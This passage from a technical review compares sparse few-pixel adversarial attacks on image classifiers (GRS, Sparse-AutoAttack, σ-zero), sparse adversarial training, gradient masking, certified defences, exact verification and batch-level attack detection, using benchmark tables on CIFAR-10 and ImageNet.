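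GRS follows its ranking of pixels to remove more closely than its ranking of pixels to add, because the removal ranking is often better. On the four robust ImageNet models, drop scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the actual effect of removing a pixel, while add scores had a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 with the actual effect of adding one. The margin loss from removing a pixel was 35% to 37% smaller when GRS chose the pixel at T = 1 than when it was chosen at random, but only 13% to 14% smaller at T = 4.

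The fourth rule is to set a new pixel's colour from the gradient's sign, then keep it fixed. In each channel, the gradient predicts which end of the range lowers the margin more, while a random choice picks the wrong end half the time. For the earlier pixel with slopes −1, 0.5 and −2, the best extreme colour lowers the predicted margin by 1.25, while a random one raises it by 0.5 on average.

These predictions have large errors, as the bound on full pixel changes implies, but they beat chance. The colour GRS chose was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the RobustBench models and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. When an earlier version of GRS chose colours at random, the attack failed on 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more images. Spending a quarter of the steps on adjusting existing colours did not help.

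Finally, GRS doesn't propose a pixel again until it has accepted another swap. A rejection leaves the image unchanged, so the gradient and both rankings also stay the same, and without this rule the attack would keep proposing the same few pixels. On the two ImageNet models that the developers used to choose settings, the add ranking helped only with this rule. Ranked additions were 1.4 and 0.2 points stronger than uniform ones with the rule, but 1.2 and 1.0 points weaker without it.

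### GRS against Sparse-AutoAttack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives each attack 10,000 steps and tests it on 1,000 or 2,000 images per model. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, so lower values mean a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better result of the two variants. Each model is labelled by its first developer or its architecture.

| Model | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero |
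|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal (linf) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT (linf) | 20 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag (l2) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang (l2) | 20 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 |
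| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18 | 50 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 |

GRS was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack in eight of the 18 main settings, significantly weaker in one and not significantly different in nine. It was weaker on the Sehwag l2 model, where the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed and GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. The gradient is unusually informative on this model, and both variants of Sparse-PGD do well on it. More computation narrowed the gap but did not close it. The earlier version of GRS still left 5.6% of images unbroken after 23,000 steps, which took about as much computation as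 the whole ensemble.

GRS was also weaker than the ensemble on the standard ImageNet model with a larger budget. With 100 pixels, GRS left 0.9% of images unbroken, compared with 0.3% for the ensemble. With 50 pixels, the ensemble was significantly stronger in one of three runs. On the Salman ResNet-50 with 20 pixels, GRS was 1.2 points behind, but the difference was not statistically significant.

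The attacks still complement each other. GRS and the ensemble together left 3.8% of images unbroken on the Gowal model, less than either did alone, and 23.4% on the ImageNet XCiT. Random restarts also help. On nine of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, two runs of 10,000 steps with the earlier version of GRS beat one run of 23,000 steps, despite using fewer steps in total. A single greedy search therefore seems to get stuck on some images.

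GRS uses as much compute as a single Sparse-PGD run, which is less than half of the ensemble's maximum. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the ensemble's three members together took 527 to 699 seconds. The ensemble's times are for running every member on every image, including those an earlier member has already broken, so it would take less time in normal use.

The comparison with Sparse-RS is less clear because a GRS step takes three times as much computation. When the developers removed all use of the gradient from the earlier version of GRS, the share of images left unbroken after the same number of steps rose by 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points. They didn't test Sparse-RS with 30,000 queries, and Zhong and Liu found that it was still improving at 10,000, so part of GRS's advantage might disappear if both attacks used the same amount of computation.

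All these results for GRS come from its developers, who say they will release the code and the results for each image. It is not established whether anyone else has reproduced them. The developers chose the attack's settings on one set of images and scored it on a separate set, which makes it less likely that tuning inflated the results.

### When gradients point the wrong way

The sAT model is the clearest case of misleading gradients. Zhong and Liu trained it on images attacked with 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD, and its accuracy on clean test images is 84.5%. With a budget of 20 pixels, the two variants of Sparse-PGD reduced that accuracy only to 75.9% and 75.3%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 36.2%. The GRS preprint reports almost the same figures, about 75% and 35%, on a subset of the images.

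The gap grows with the budget. In tests with the earlier version of GRS, raising the budget from 5 to 30 pixels lowered robust accuracy from 80.1% to 72.0% under the better variant of Sparse-PGD, and from 73.0% to 19.5% under Sparse-RS. An evaluator who used only Sparse-PGD would conclude that the model withstands 30 changed pixels on most images, but it fails on at least four out of five.

Zhong and Liu attribute this kind of gradient masking to the non-convex budget, arguing that the projection often moves the perturbation away from the gradient direction. But the measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* point to a problem with the gradient itself. On sAT, the rank correlation with the true effects was −0.24 for the add scores and −0.15 for the drop scores, so pixels that looked useful tended to be worse than average even before any projection. The gradient's choice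 of colour was also no better than chance.

The most likely cause is that the model was trained only to resist the perturbations that Sparse-PGD found in 20 steps, which it could do by making the gradient unhelpful as well as by becoming more robust. Models that Zhong and Liu trained against PGD0 show the same pattern. On one of them, Sparse-PGD left at least 27.3% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 4.9%. On current evidence, some of sAT's robustness still seems genuine, because Sparse-RS breaks nearly all images on a standard model with the same budget.

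SAIF, another gradient attack, beat Sparse-PGD on a version of sAT for 100 ImageNet classes, although Zhong and Liu write that Sparse-PGD is always the best gradient attack on such models. Sparse-PGD left about 78% of images unbroken, SAIF left 69.0% and Sparse-RS left 61.4%.

GRS does surprisingly well on sAT and sTRADES, given that the gradient misranks pixels on both models. It matched Sparse-RS on sAT and was 3.4 points stronger on sTRADES, and its developers can't explain why. The ban on repeated proposals clearly matters on sTRADES, because removing it raised the share of images left unbroken from 58.0% to 62.0%. But the earlier version of GRS, which had no ban and followed the drop ranking more loosely, also left 58.0% unbroken. The ban may therefore mainly undo the harm from closely following a drop ranking that is wrong on this model.

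### Two rankings that disagree

σ-zero leads one published comparison and does badly in another. Cinà and colleagues report that it beat Sparse-RS, PGD0 and both variants of Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 configurations. In the GRS preprint, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images unbroken on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, where Sparse-AutoAttack left 5% to 14%. The two comparisons differ in several ways:

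| | Comparison by Cinà's team | Comparison in the GRS preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the budget | Features | Pixels |
| Budget on robust CIFAR-10 models | 24, 50 or 100 | 20 |
| Budget for σ-zero on ImageNet | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| Steps | 1,000, or 2,000 for Sparse-RS | 10,000 |
| When σ-zero stops | Once it fits the budget | After all 10,000 steps |

The claim that σ-zero did best on 17 of the 18 models is slightly overstated. With 50 features, C4 is the only model on which another attack did better. With 24 features, another attack led on five of the twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, though never by more than one percentage point. On C6, for example, Sparse-RS succeeded on 76.6% of images and σ-zero on 75.6%. On ImageNet, σ-zero led on all six models, usually by a wide margin.

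The number of steps explains part of the disagreement, but only for Sparse-RS. On C1 with 24 features, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 4.6 points when σ-zero took 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS took 2,000. When Cinà and colleagues allowed five times as many steps, Sparse-RS led by 2.0 points. On C10, the same increase cut σ-zero's lead over Sparse-RS from 9.2 points to 1.1. σ-zero's lead over the better variant of Sparse-PGD changed much less, from 10.7 to 9.0 points on C1 and from 8.9 to 9.2 on C10.

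σ-zero's minimum-norm aim could also put it at a disadvantage, but stopping it early made almost no difference to its success rate. With 24 features on C1, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images when it stopped as soon as it fit the budget and on 76.5% when it ran to the end. Early stopping mainly saved queries, about two thirds of them in this case. This doesn't rule out an advantage for attacks that use all k changes throughout the search, since σ-zero does not do so in either version.

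Whether the budget counts features or pixels probably matters most. In the GRS comparison, σ-zero's official code ran with its default settings and no budget. That code minimises the number of changed features, but an attack counted as successful if the returned image differed from the original in at most k pixels. Suppose σ-zero finds one adversarial image with 45 changed features in 15 pixels and another with 30 changed features in 25 pixels. It returns the second image, which exceeds a limit of 20 pixels, although the first would have passed.

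ATOS shows how much this mismatch can matter, since its feature version changed 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and its pixel version only 6. The results for PGD0, which was built for pixel budgets, also fit this explanation. When Cinà and colleagues gave both attacks 24 features, PGD0 was 16 to 48 points behind σ-zero on every CIFAR-10 model, but in the GRS preprint it beat σ-zero on six of the nine robust RobustBench models. PGD0 also had 100 restarts in the preprint, so the change of unit may not explain the whole reversal.

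MNIST is a useful check because its images are grey, which makes the two counts the same. With a budget of 24, σ-zero was 0.9 points ahead of the best fixed-budget attack on one MNIST model and 0.8 points behind on the other. With five times as many steps, it was 0.5 points ahead on the first and 0.2 behind on the second. So σ-zero is about as strong as the best fixed-budget attack when the choice of count doesn't affect the comparison. These results cover only two small networks, and the best fixed-budget attack was different on each.

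Three ImageNet models appear in both comparisons. On the XCiT, σ-zero led Sparse-PGD by 12.5 points with 100 features but trailed it by 6.7 points with 50 pixels. More steps can't explain this reversal, because σ-zero still led by 11.1 points when Cinà and colleagues used 5,000 steps. On the other two models, σ-zero did well whether the limit counted features or pixels. With 50 pixels on the Wong model, it failed to break 6.9% of images, fewer than any single member of Sparse-AutoAttack and statistically tied with GRS. On the Salman ResNet-18, it came within 0.2 points of Sparse-PGD, though GRS was 1.5 points stronger.

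σ-zero also drew level with GRS on the Salman ResNet-50, which only the GRS preprint tested. These results are impressive for an attack that was minimising the wrong quantity, and they show that the mismatch matters less on some models than on others.

A fairer test would adapt σ-zero to pixels. Its smooth count could group each pixel's three channels, as ATOS does, and its threshold could keep or reset whole pixels, as PDPGD does. Neither comparison includes this version of σ-zero, or a version of GRS that works with features.

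## Sparse attacks compared with l1, l2 and linf attacks on standard and robust classifiers

A different attack can look strongest when sparsity is measured in pixels instead of features. Models that look robust under one norm may not look robust under another, because the norms allow very different perturbations.

### What each budget allows

An attacker who changes 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can alter 60 of its 3,072 colour values. If all 60 move the full distance between 0 and 1, the perturbation has an l1 norm of 60, an l2 norm of about 7.7 and an linf norm of 1. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets for these norms are 12, 0.5 and 8/255, so the perturbation exceeds them by factors of about 5, 15 and 32. Whatever the original colours, every value is at least 0.5 away from one end of its range, so the 60 values can always reach an l1 norm of 30 and an l2 norm of 3.9, which are still well over budget.

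Conversely, an linf attack with a budget of 8/255 can change all 1,024 pixels. The perturbation's l2 norm is at most 1.7, but it can change about fifty times as many pixels as a 20-pixel budget allows. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a model can withstand every perturbation in one set and still fail on some in the other.

The l1 budget comes closest to a sparse one. Four pixels have twelve colour values, each of which can change by at most 1, so an l1 budget of 12 includes every possible change to four pixels. A model that withstood all perturbations within that budget would also withstand any four-pixel attack. An l2 budget of 0.5 excludes any change of more than 0.5 to a single colour value.

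In a linear model, the two kinds of robustness can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that every input can move by a full unit in the direction that lowers the margin. An linf attack then lowers the margin by its budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and an l2 attack lowers it by its budget times the l2 norm of the weights. An l1 attack lowers it by its budget times the largest absolute weight, provided that at least twelve inputs share that weight. A sparse attack lowers it by the sum of the largest weights within its reach. Here are the drops for two sets of weights:

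| Weights | linf, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on all 3,072 inputs | 96 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| 1 on the 60 inputs of 20 pixels, 0 elsewhere | 1.9 | 3.9 | 12 | 60 |

Concentrating the weights on 20 pixels removes 98% of the linf attack's effect but none of the sparse attack's. Training this model against linf attacks requires reducing the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to leave a few large weights and set the rest to zero. Training against sparse attacks requires shrinking the largest weights, which favours many small ones. Deep networks don't follow this pattern strictly, since linf training also makes them harder to attack by changing a few pixels, though less so than l1 training.

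### Accuracy with 20 changed pixels

Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 20 pixels on 15 CIFAR-10 models, using the whole test set. For l1, l2 and linf training they chose competitive models that other researchers had published. The last column of the table divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

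| Training | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| linf, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% | 6–8% |
| l2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% | 5–15% |
| l1, 12 | 2 | 76.2%, 80.7% | 16.8%, 16.9% | 22%, 21% |
| PGD0 | 2 | 77.5%, 90.0% | 2.4%, 4.5% | 3%, 5% |
| sAT | 1 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 43% |
| sTRADES | 1 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 69% |

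*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a rerun of the ensemble on ten of these models, with 1,000 or 2,000 test images per model. Every result was within 1.2 percentage points of Zhong and Liu's.

Robust accuracy near 5% doesn't mean that linf and l2 training achieve nothing. The same preprint also varied the budget for some models. These are the robust accuracies under Sparse-AutoAttack:

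| Model | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Gowal (linf) | 44.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Sehwag (l2) | 59.7% | 31.3% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| sAT | 72.9% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

Changing 5 pixels does about as much damage to the standard model as changing 20 does to the linf-trained and l2-trained models. The l2-trained model is 15 points ahead of the linf-trained one with 5 pixels changed but slightly behind with 20, so a comparison at a single budget could favour either.

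Minimum-norm attacks do not require choosing a budget. In experiments by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero changed a median of 5 features on the standard model C5, 11 on the linf-trained C1 and 15 on the l2-trained C2. On the two l1-trained models, the medians were 20 for C4 and 32 for C3. The training types rank in the same order as at 5 pixels, with l1 training the most robust.

Medians are also biased, because an image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing zero changes. C4 misclassifies 23.8% of clean images, so its median is the number of changes that is enough to fool it on only 34% of the images it classifies correctly. For C3, which misclassifies 12.9%, that share is 43%. C4's lower median is therefore partly due to its lower clean accuracy. The same effect explains why every attack had a median of zero on the ImageNet models I5 and I6.

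### Separating training from architecture and clean accuracy

Eight of Zhong and Liu's models share one architecture, a small residual network called PreActResNet-18. Their robust accuracy ranges from 2.4% to 61.7%, so architecture can't explain the large differences in the first table. Within this group, robust accuracy was 5.3% for the linf-trained model, 7.2% for the l2-trained model and about 17% for the two l1-trained models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the developers also used different training data. For example, the linf-trained model's data included artificially generated images.

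According to Zhong and Liu, l1 training has an advantage because the l1 norm is the tightest convex relaxation of the l0 norm, and because l1 attacks produce fairly sparse perturbations, so the model trains on examples similar to sparse attacks. The geometry supports this explanation, since only the l1 budget, of the three usual ones, includes every full change to a few pixels.

There is no comparable difference between linf and l2 training. Two research groups each published a pair of models, one per norm, with the same architecture and general method. In the ResNet-18 pair, the linf-trained model scored 6.7% and the l2-trained one 4.9%. The order was reversed in the much wider WideResNet-28-10 pair, with 5.9% for linf and 10.2% for l2. Width alone doesn't consistently help either, since the four linf-trained models scored 5.3% and 6.7% with small networks and 5.9% and 6.1% with wide ones.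 The training recipe matters even when the norm and architecture are the same, as two l2-trained WideResNets scored 10.2% and 14.1%.

Transformers may have an advantage on larger images. On ImageNet, when Sparse-AutoAttack could change 50 pixels, the linf-trained XCiT, a vision transformer, kept 28.4% accuracy, compared with 7.6% for each of the linf-trained ResNet-50 models by Salman and by Wong. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because the two ResNets classify 64.0% and 55.6% of clean images correctly and still get only 12% and 14% of those right under attack. XCiT's share would be at least 28% even if it classified every clean image correctly. On CIFAR-10, its lead over the linf-trained convolutional networks was much smaller, at 8.9% against 5.2% to 7.6%. XCiT also had its own training recipe, so these results don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

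Clean accuracy matters most when the budget is small. With 20 pixels, a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 kept 17.6% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 16.9% of Wong's linf-trained model. The standard network is still easier to attack, because it loses a larger share of the images it classified correctly. Wong's model keeps about 30% of them. The standard network would match that share only if its clean accuracy were 58%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 is considerably more accurate. With 50 pixels, Wong's model also had higher accuracy under attack, with 7.6% against 2.6%.

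### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training with PGD0 against few-pixel changes produced models that withstand little besides PGD0. Zhong and Liu combined PGD0 with two training methods. The resulting models kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy against PGD0 but only 2.4% and 4.5% against Sparse-AutoAttack, lower than any l1-trained, l2-trained or linf-trained model in the comparison.

For sAT, Zhong and Liu replaced PGD0 with 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD per batch and trained the network on the attacked images. They also made three changes to suit such a short attack:

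1. Each batch uses either the projected or the unprojected variant, chosen at random, which costs no more than always using the same one.
2. The attack redraws its pixel scores after ten unchanged iterations instead of three, because frequent restarts would leave too few iterations to improve a perturbation.
3. The training budget is larger than the test budget. On CIFAR-10, Zhong and Liu trained with 120 pixels and tested with 20.

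The large training budget, an idea taken from l1 training, is meant to strengthen the model. A short attack with 120 pixels may also be about as damaging as a long one with fewer pixels, although Zhong and Liu don't test this explanation in their main results.

sTRADES uses the same attack with a different loss. TRADES, an established training method, teaches the network to classify the clean image correctly and adds a penalty when its predictions for the clean and attacked images differ. The network therefore always learns from clean images, whereas sAT trains only on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, sTRADES was better in both respects, with a clean accuracy of 89.8% against 84.5% and a robust accuracy of 61.7% against 36.2%. The TRADES version of PGD0 training also had much higher clean accuracy than the plain version, but it gained only two points of robust accuracy.

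On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 4.1 points lower for sTRADES than for the standard model, and 9.4 points lower for sAT. The difference varies by data set. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, sAT classified 86.2% of clean images correctly and the standard model 83.0%, though the test used only 500 images, so the gap may be partly due to chance. On a data set of German traffic signs, sAT scored 99.8% and the standard model 99.9%. When Sparse-AutoAttack could change 600 pixels of each sign, about 1.2% of the image, sAT still classified 85.4% correctly, compared with 0.3% for the standard model.

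This kind of training takes a lot of compute, because 20 attack iterations add as many as 20 forward and backward passes to the one in an ordinary weight update. For dense norms, developers often reduce the compute with one-step attacks, but Zhong and Liu warn that these can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model becomes robust to the weak training attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. The risk is probably greater for sparse attacks, because a one-step sparse attack has to choose all its pixels from a single gradient, which often ranks them poorly.

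The PGD0 results show that longer attacks don't remove the risk. Models trained with Sparse-PGD also look much more robust to that attack than to random search, because their gradients are misleading. GRS lowers the figure for sTRADES further, to 58.0%.

Fast training against l1 attacks takes less compute but gives weaker results. The l1-trained model with 16.8% robust accuracy was trained with a fast method by Jiang and colleagues. The model trained with the slower l1-APGD attack had 16.9% robust accuracy and 4.5 points higher clean accuracy.

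### Patches that fit the pixel budget

Zhong and Liu's own patch experiments show that the main robust accuracy figures for sparse-trained models are too high. They attacked sTRADES with two 3 by 3 patches, which together change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who can change any 20 pixels could make the same changes. The patch version of Sparse-AutoAttack left only 46.7% of images correctly classified, compared with 61.7% for the version that can choose any 20 pixels. The model's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore can't be higher than 46.7%.

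The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100. With a budget of 200 pixels, the general version of Sparse-AutoAttack left sAT with 61.2% accuracy. Two 10 by 10 patches, which also change at most 200 pixels, left it with 10.0%. A single 14 by 14 patch, which covers 196 pixels, left it with 14.6%.

Zhong and Liu's training budgets, 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet-100, allow every one of these patches, although their paper treats patches as a type of perturbation unseen in training. The attack used in training probably didn't find them often enough. The general ensemble also missed them, even with up to 10,000 iterations per attack. Restricting the search to patches evidently makes it much easier, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 900 positions for a 3 by 3 patch.

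On standard models, patches are slightly weaker than scattered pixels. The two 3 by 3 patches reduced the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 1.7%, whereas 20 free pixels reduced it to 0%. The patch results cover only standard and sparse-trained models, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall for models trained against l1, l2 or linf attacks. sTRADES could still be the most robust model at 20 pixels, but its lead is less certain than it appears in the first table.

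Training on perturbations of the same shape as the attack improves robustness. Against one 5 by 5 patch, a version of sTRADES trained on that shape kept 55.9% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for the version trained on scattered pixels. A version of sTRADES trained on 3 by 3 patches kept 72.3% against two such patches, and a version of sAT trained on 10 by 10 patches kept 35.8% on ImageNet-100.

The main experiments don't measure how robust sAT and sTRADES models are to l1, l2 or linf attacks. There is little reason to expect much protection, because an linf attack can change all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, more than eight times as many as the attack used in training, and a model can learn to ignore a few extreme pixels without becoming less sensitive to small changes across the whole image.

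### Lower bounds by random ablation

Every robust accuracy given so far is only an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. One way to get such a proof is to change how the classifier works.

Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, keeps a small random selection of pixels and hides all the others. A network trained on such images predicts a class, the procedure repeats with many random selections, and the final answer is the class with the most votes. If the image has d pixels, the procedure keeps e of them and the attacker changes k, then the probability that a selection contains none of the changed pixels is

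C(d − k, e)/C(d, e).

Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. When a selection contains no changed pixel, the network's input and vote stay the same, so the attacker can change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the leading class has a share above 1/2 + Δ, it keeps its majority however the attacker changes the k pixels.

On a CIFAR-10 image with e = 50 and k = 10, Δ is about 0.40, so the leading class needs about 90% of the votes. With k = 20, Δ rises to about 0.64, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. To certify 20 changed pixels by this rule, the procedure can keep at most 34 of the 1,024 pixels, and the network has to recognise the object from about 3% of the image almost every time.

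The certificate doesn't depend on any attack or on the network's gradients, but it applies only to the voting procedure, not to the underlying network on its own. There are too many selections to test them all, so the vote shares are estimated from a random sample and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. *FocusBranch* notes that such certificates are strong but make inference much slower.

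### Exact verification

A verifier tries to prove that an unmodified network is robust around a given image. FocusBranch first computes a linear lower bound on the margin that holds for every allowed perturbation. The minimum of this bound under a pixel budget is easy to find by adding up the largest contributions.

Suppose the linear function equals 2 on the clean image, and the three most influential pixels can lower it by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the attacker can change two pixels, the function can't fall below 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the prediction is safe. With three pixels it can fall to 0, which is inconclusive because the true margin may be well above the linear function.

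The verifier then splits the problem into cases. One case might contain the perturbations that change the fourth pixel and at most two others. For these, the function can't fall below 2 − (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2, so the case is safe. The other cases need more work, but each covers fewer perturbations than the original problem, which usually allows a tighter linear function. The verifier can also handle many combinations of pixels together by restricting the changes to a larger group of pixels. If a case specifies every pixel that changes and the bound is still inconclusive, an exact solver settles it. Before it starts, FocusBranch samples cases of different kinds and chooses the way of splitting that should be fastest.

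The developers tested eleven small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of grey clothing images, on 100 images each. They first ran σ-zero and left out every image for which an adversarial example was already known. The remaining images give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the verified ones give a lower bound. For four of the networks, the true robust accuracy on the 100 images lies in these ranges:

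| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfc1 (MNIST, fully connected) | 91% | 81–82% | 47–68% | 13–59% |
| afc5 (MNIST, fully connected, l0-trained) | 89% | 80% | 61–70% | 29–60% |
| bcv2 (MNIST, convolutional) | 84% | 74% | 67% | 55–62% |
| bcv7 (Fashion-MNIST, convolutional) | 68% | 54–60% | 32–54% | 4–47% |

Where only one figure is given, the two bounds are equal. With three pixels, the bounds were equal on all eleven networks, so σ-zero found an adversarial example for every image that had one. With four pixels, it missed at most 10 of the 1,100 combinations of image and network. This is unusually direct evidence that a sparse attack can come very close to the true minimum, although it covers only small networks, greyscale images and tiny budgets.

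The developers adapted afc5 from bfc1 and trained it against l0 perturbations, using a method designed to make networks easier to certify. This training made robustness easier to prove but did not make the network noticeably harder to attack. In the rows for the two networks, σ-zero left almost the same number of images unbroken, but FocusBranch verified more of them on afc5, with 61 against 47 on bfc1 at five pixels.

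At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of the 740 remaining combinations within its 30-minute limit for each, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. Successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. At six pixels, the share verified fell to 57%.

Verification is much harder on CIFAR-10. FocusBranch's developers tested ten images on a network with 4,852 neurons, allowing three pixels to change. The network classified nine images correctly. Five of those had no known adversarial example, and FocusBranch verified four of the five. Three pixels can be chosen in about 180 million ways. There is no prospect yet of using this method to prove how much accuracy the robust CIFAR-10 models in the first comparison keep when 20 pixels can change.

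### Detecting attacked images

A system can also try to detect attacks instead of withstanding them. *USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using features from just before the classifier's final layer. One statistic compares how spread out the two sets' features are. For the other, the method adds random noise to each image and measures how its features change, since adversarial images often lie near a decision boundary and react differently. To set the alarm threshold, the method mixes the two sets at random many times and recalculates the combined statistic each time. The threshold is chosen so that at most 5% of clean batches cause an alarm.

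The test detected every batch of ten images perturbed by an linf attack with a budget of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while the best earlier method detected 75% of them. When the attacker knew the test and tried to evade it, the detection rate fell to 82% for batches of ten but stayed at 99.8% for batches of 20. In a batch of 50 that mixed attacked and clean images, the test raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 images were attacked and 35% of the time when 10 were.

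The developers also ran the test on sparse perturbations from Sparse-PGD, but their evasion experiments used an attacker with an linf budget, so they don't show how well the test would detect a few-pixel attack designed to avoid it. The alarm applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't identify the attacked image, and a harmless change in the kind of images that users submit can also trigger it. An attacker who needs only one misclassification could submit a single altered image, which would make up 2% of a batch of 50. The test missed most attacks even when altered images made up 20% of the batch.
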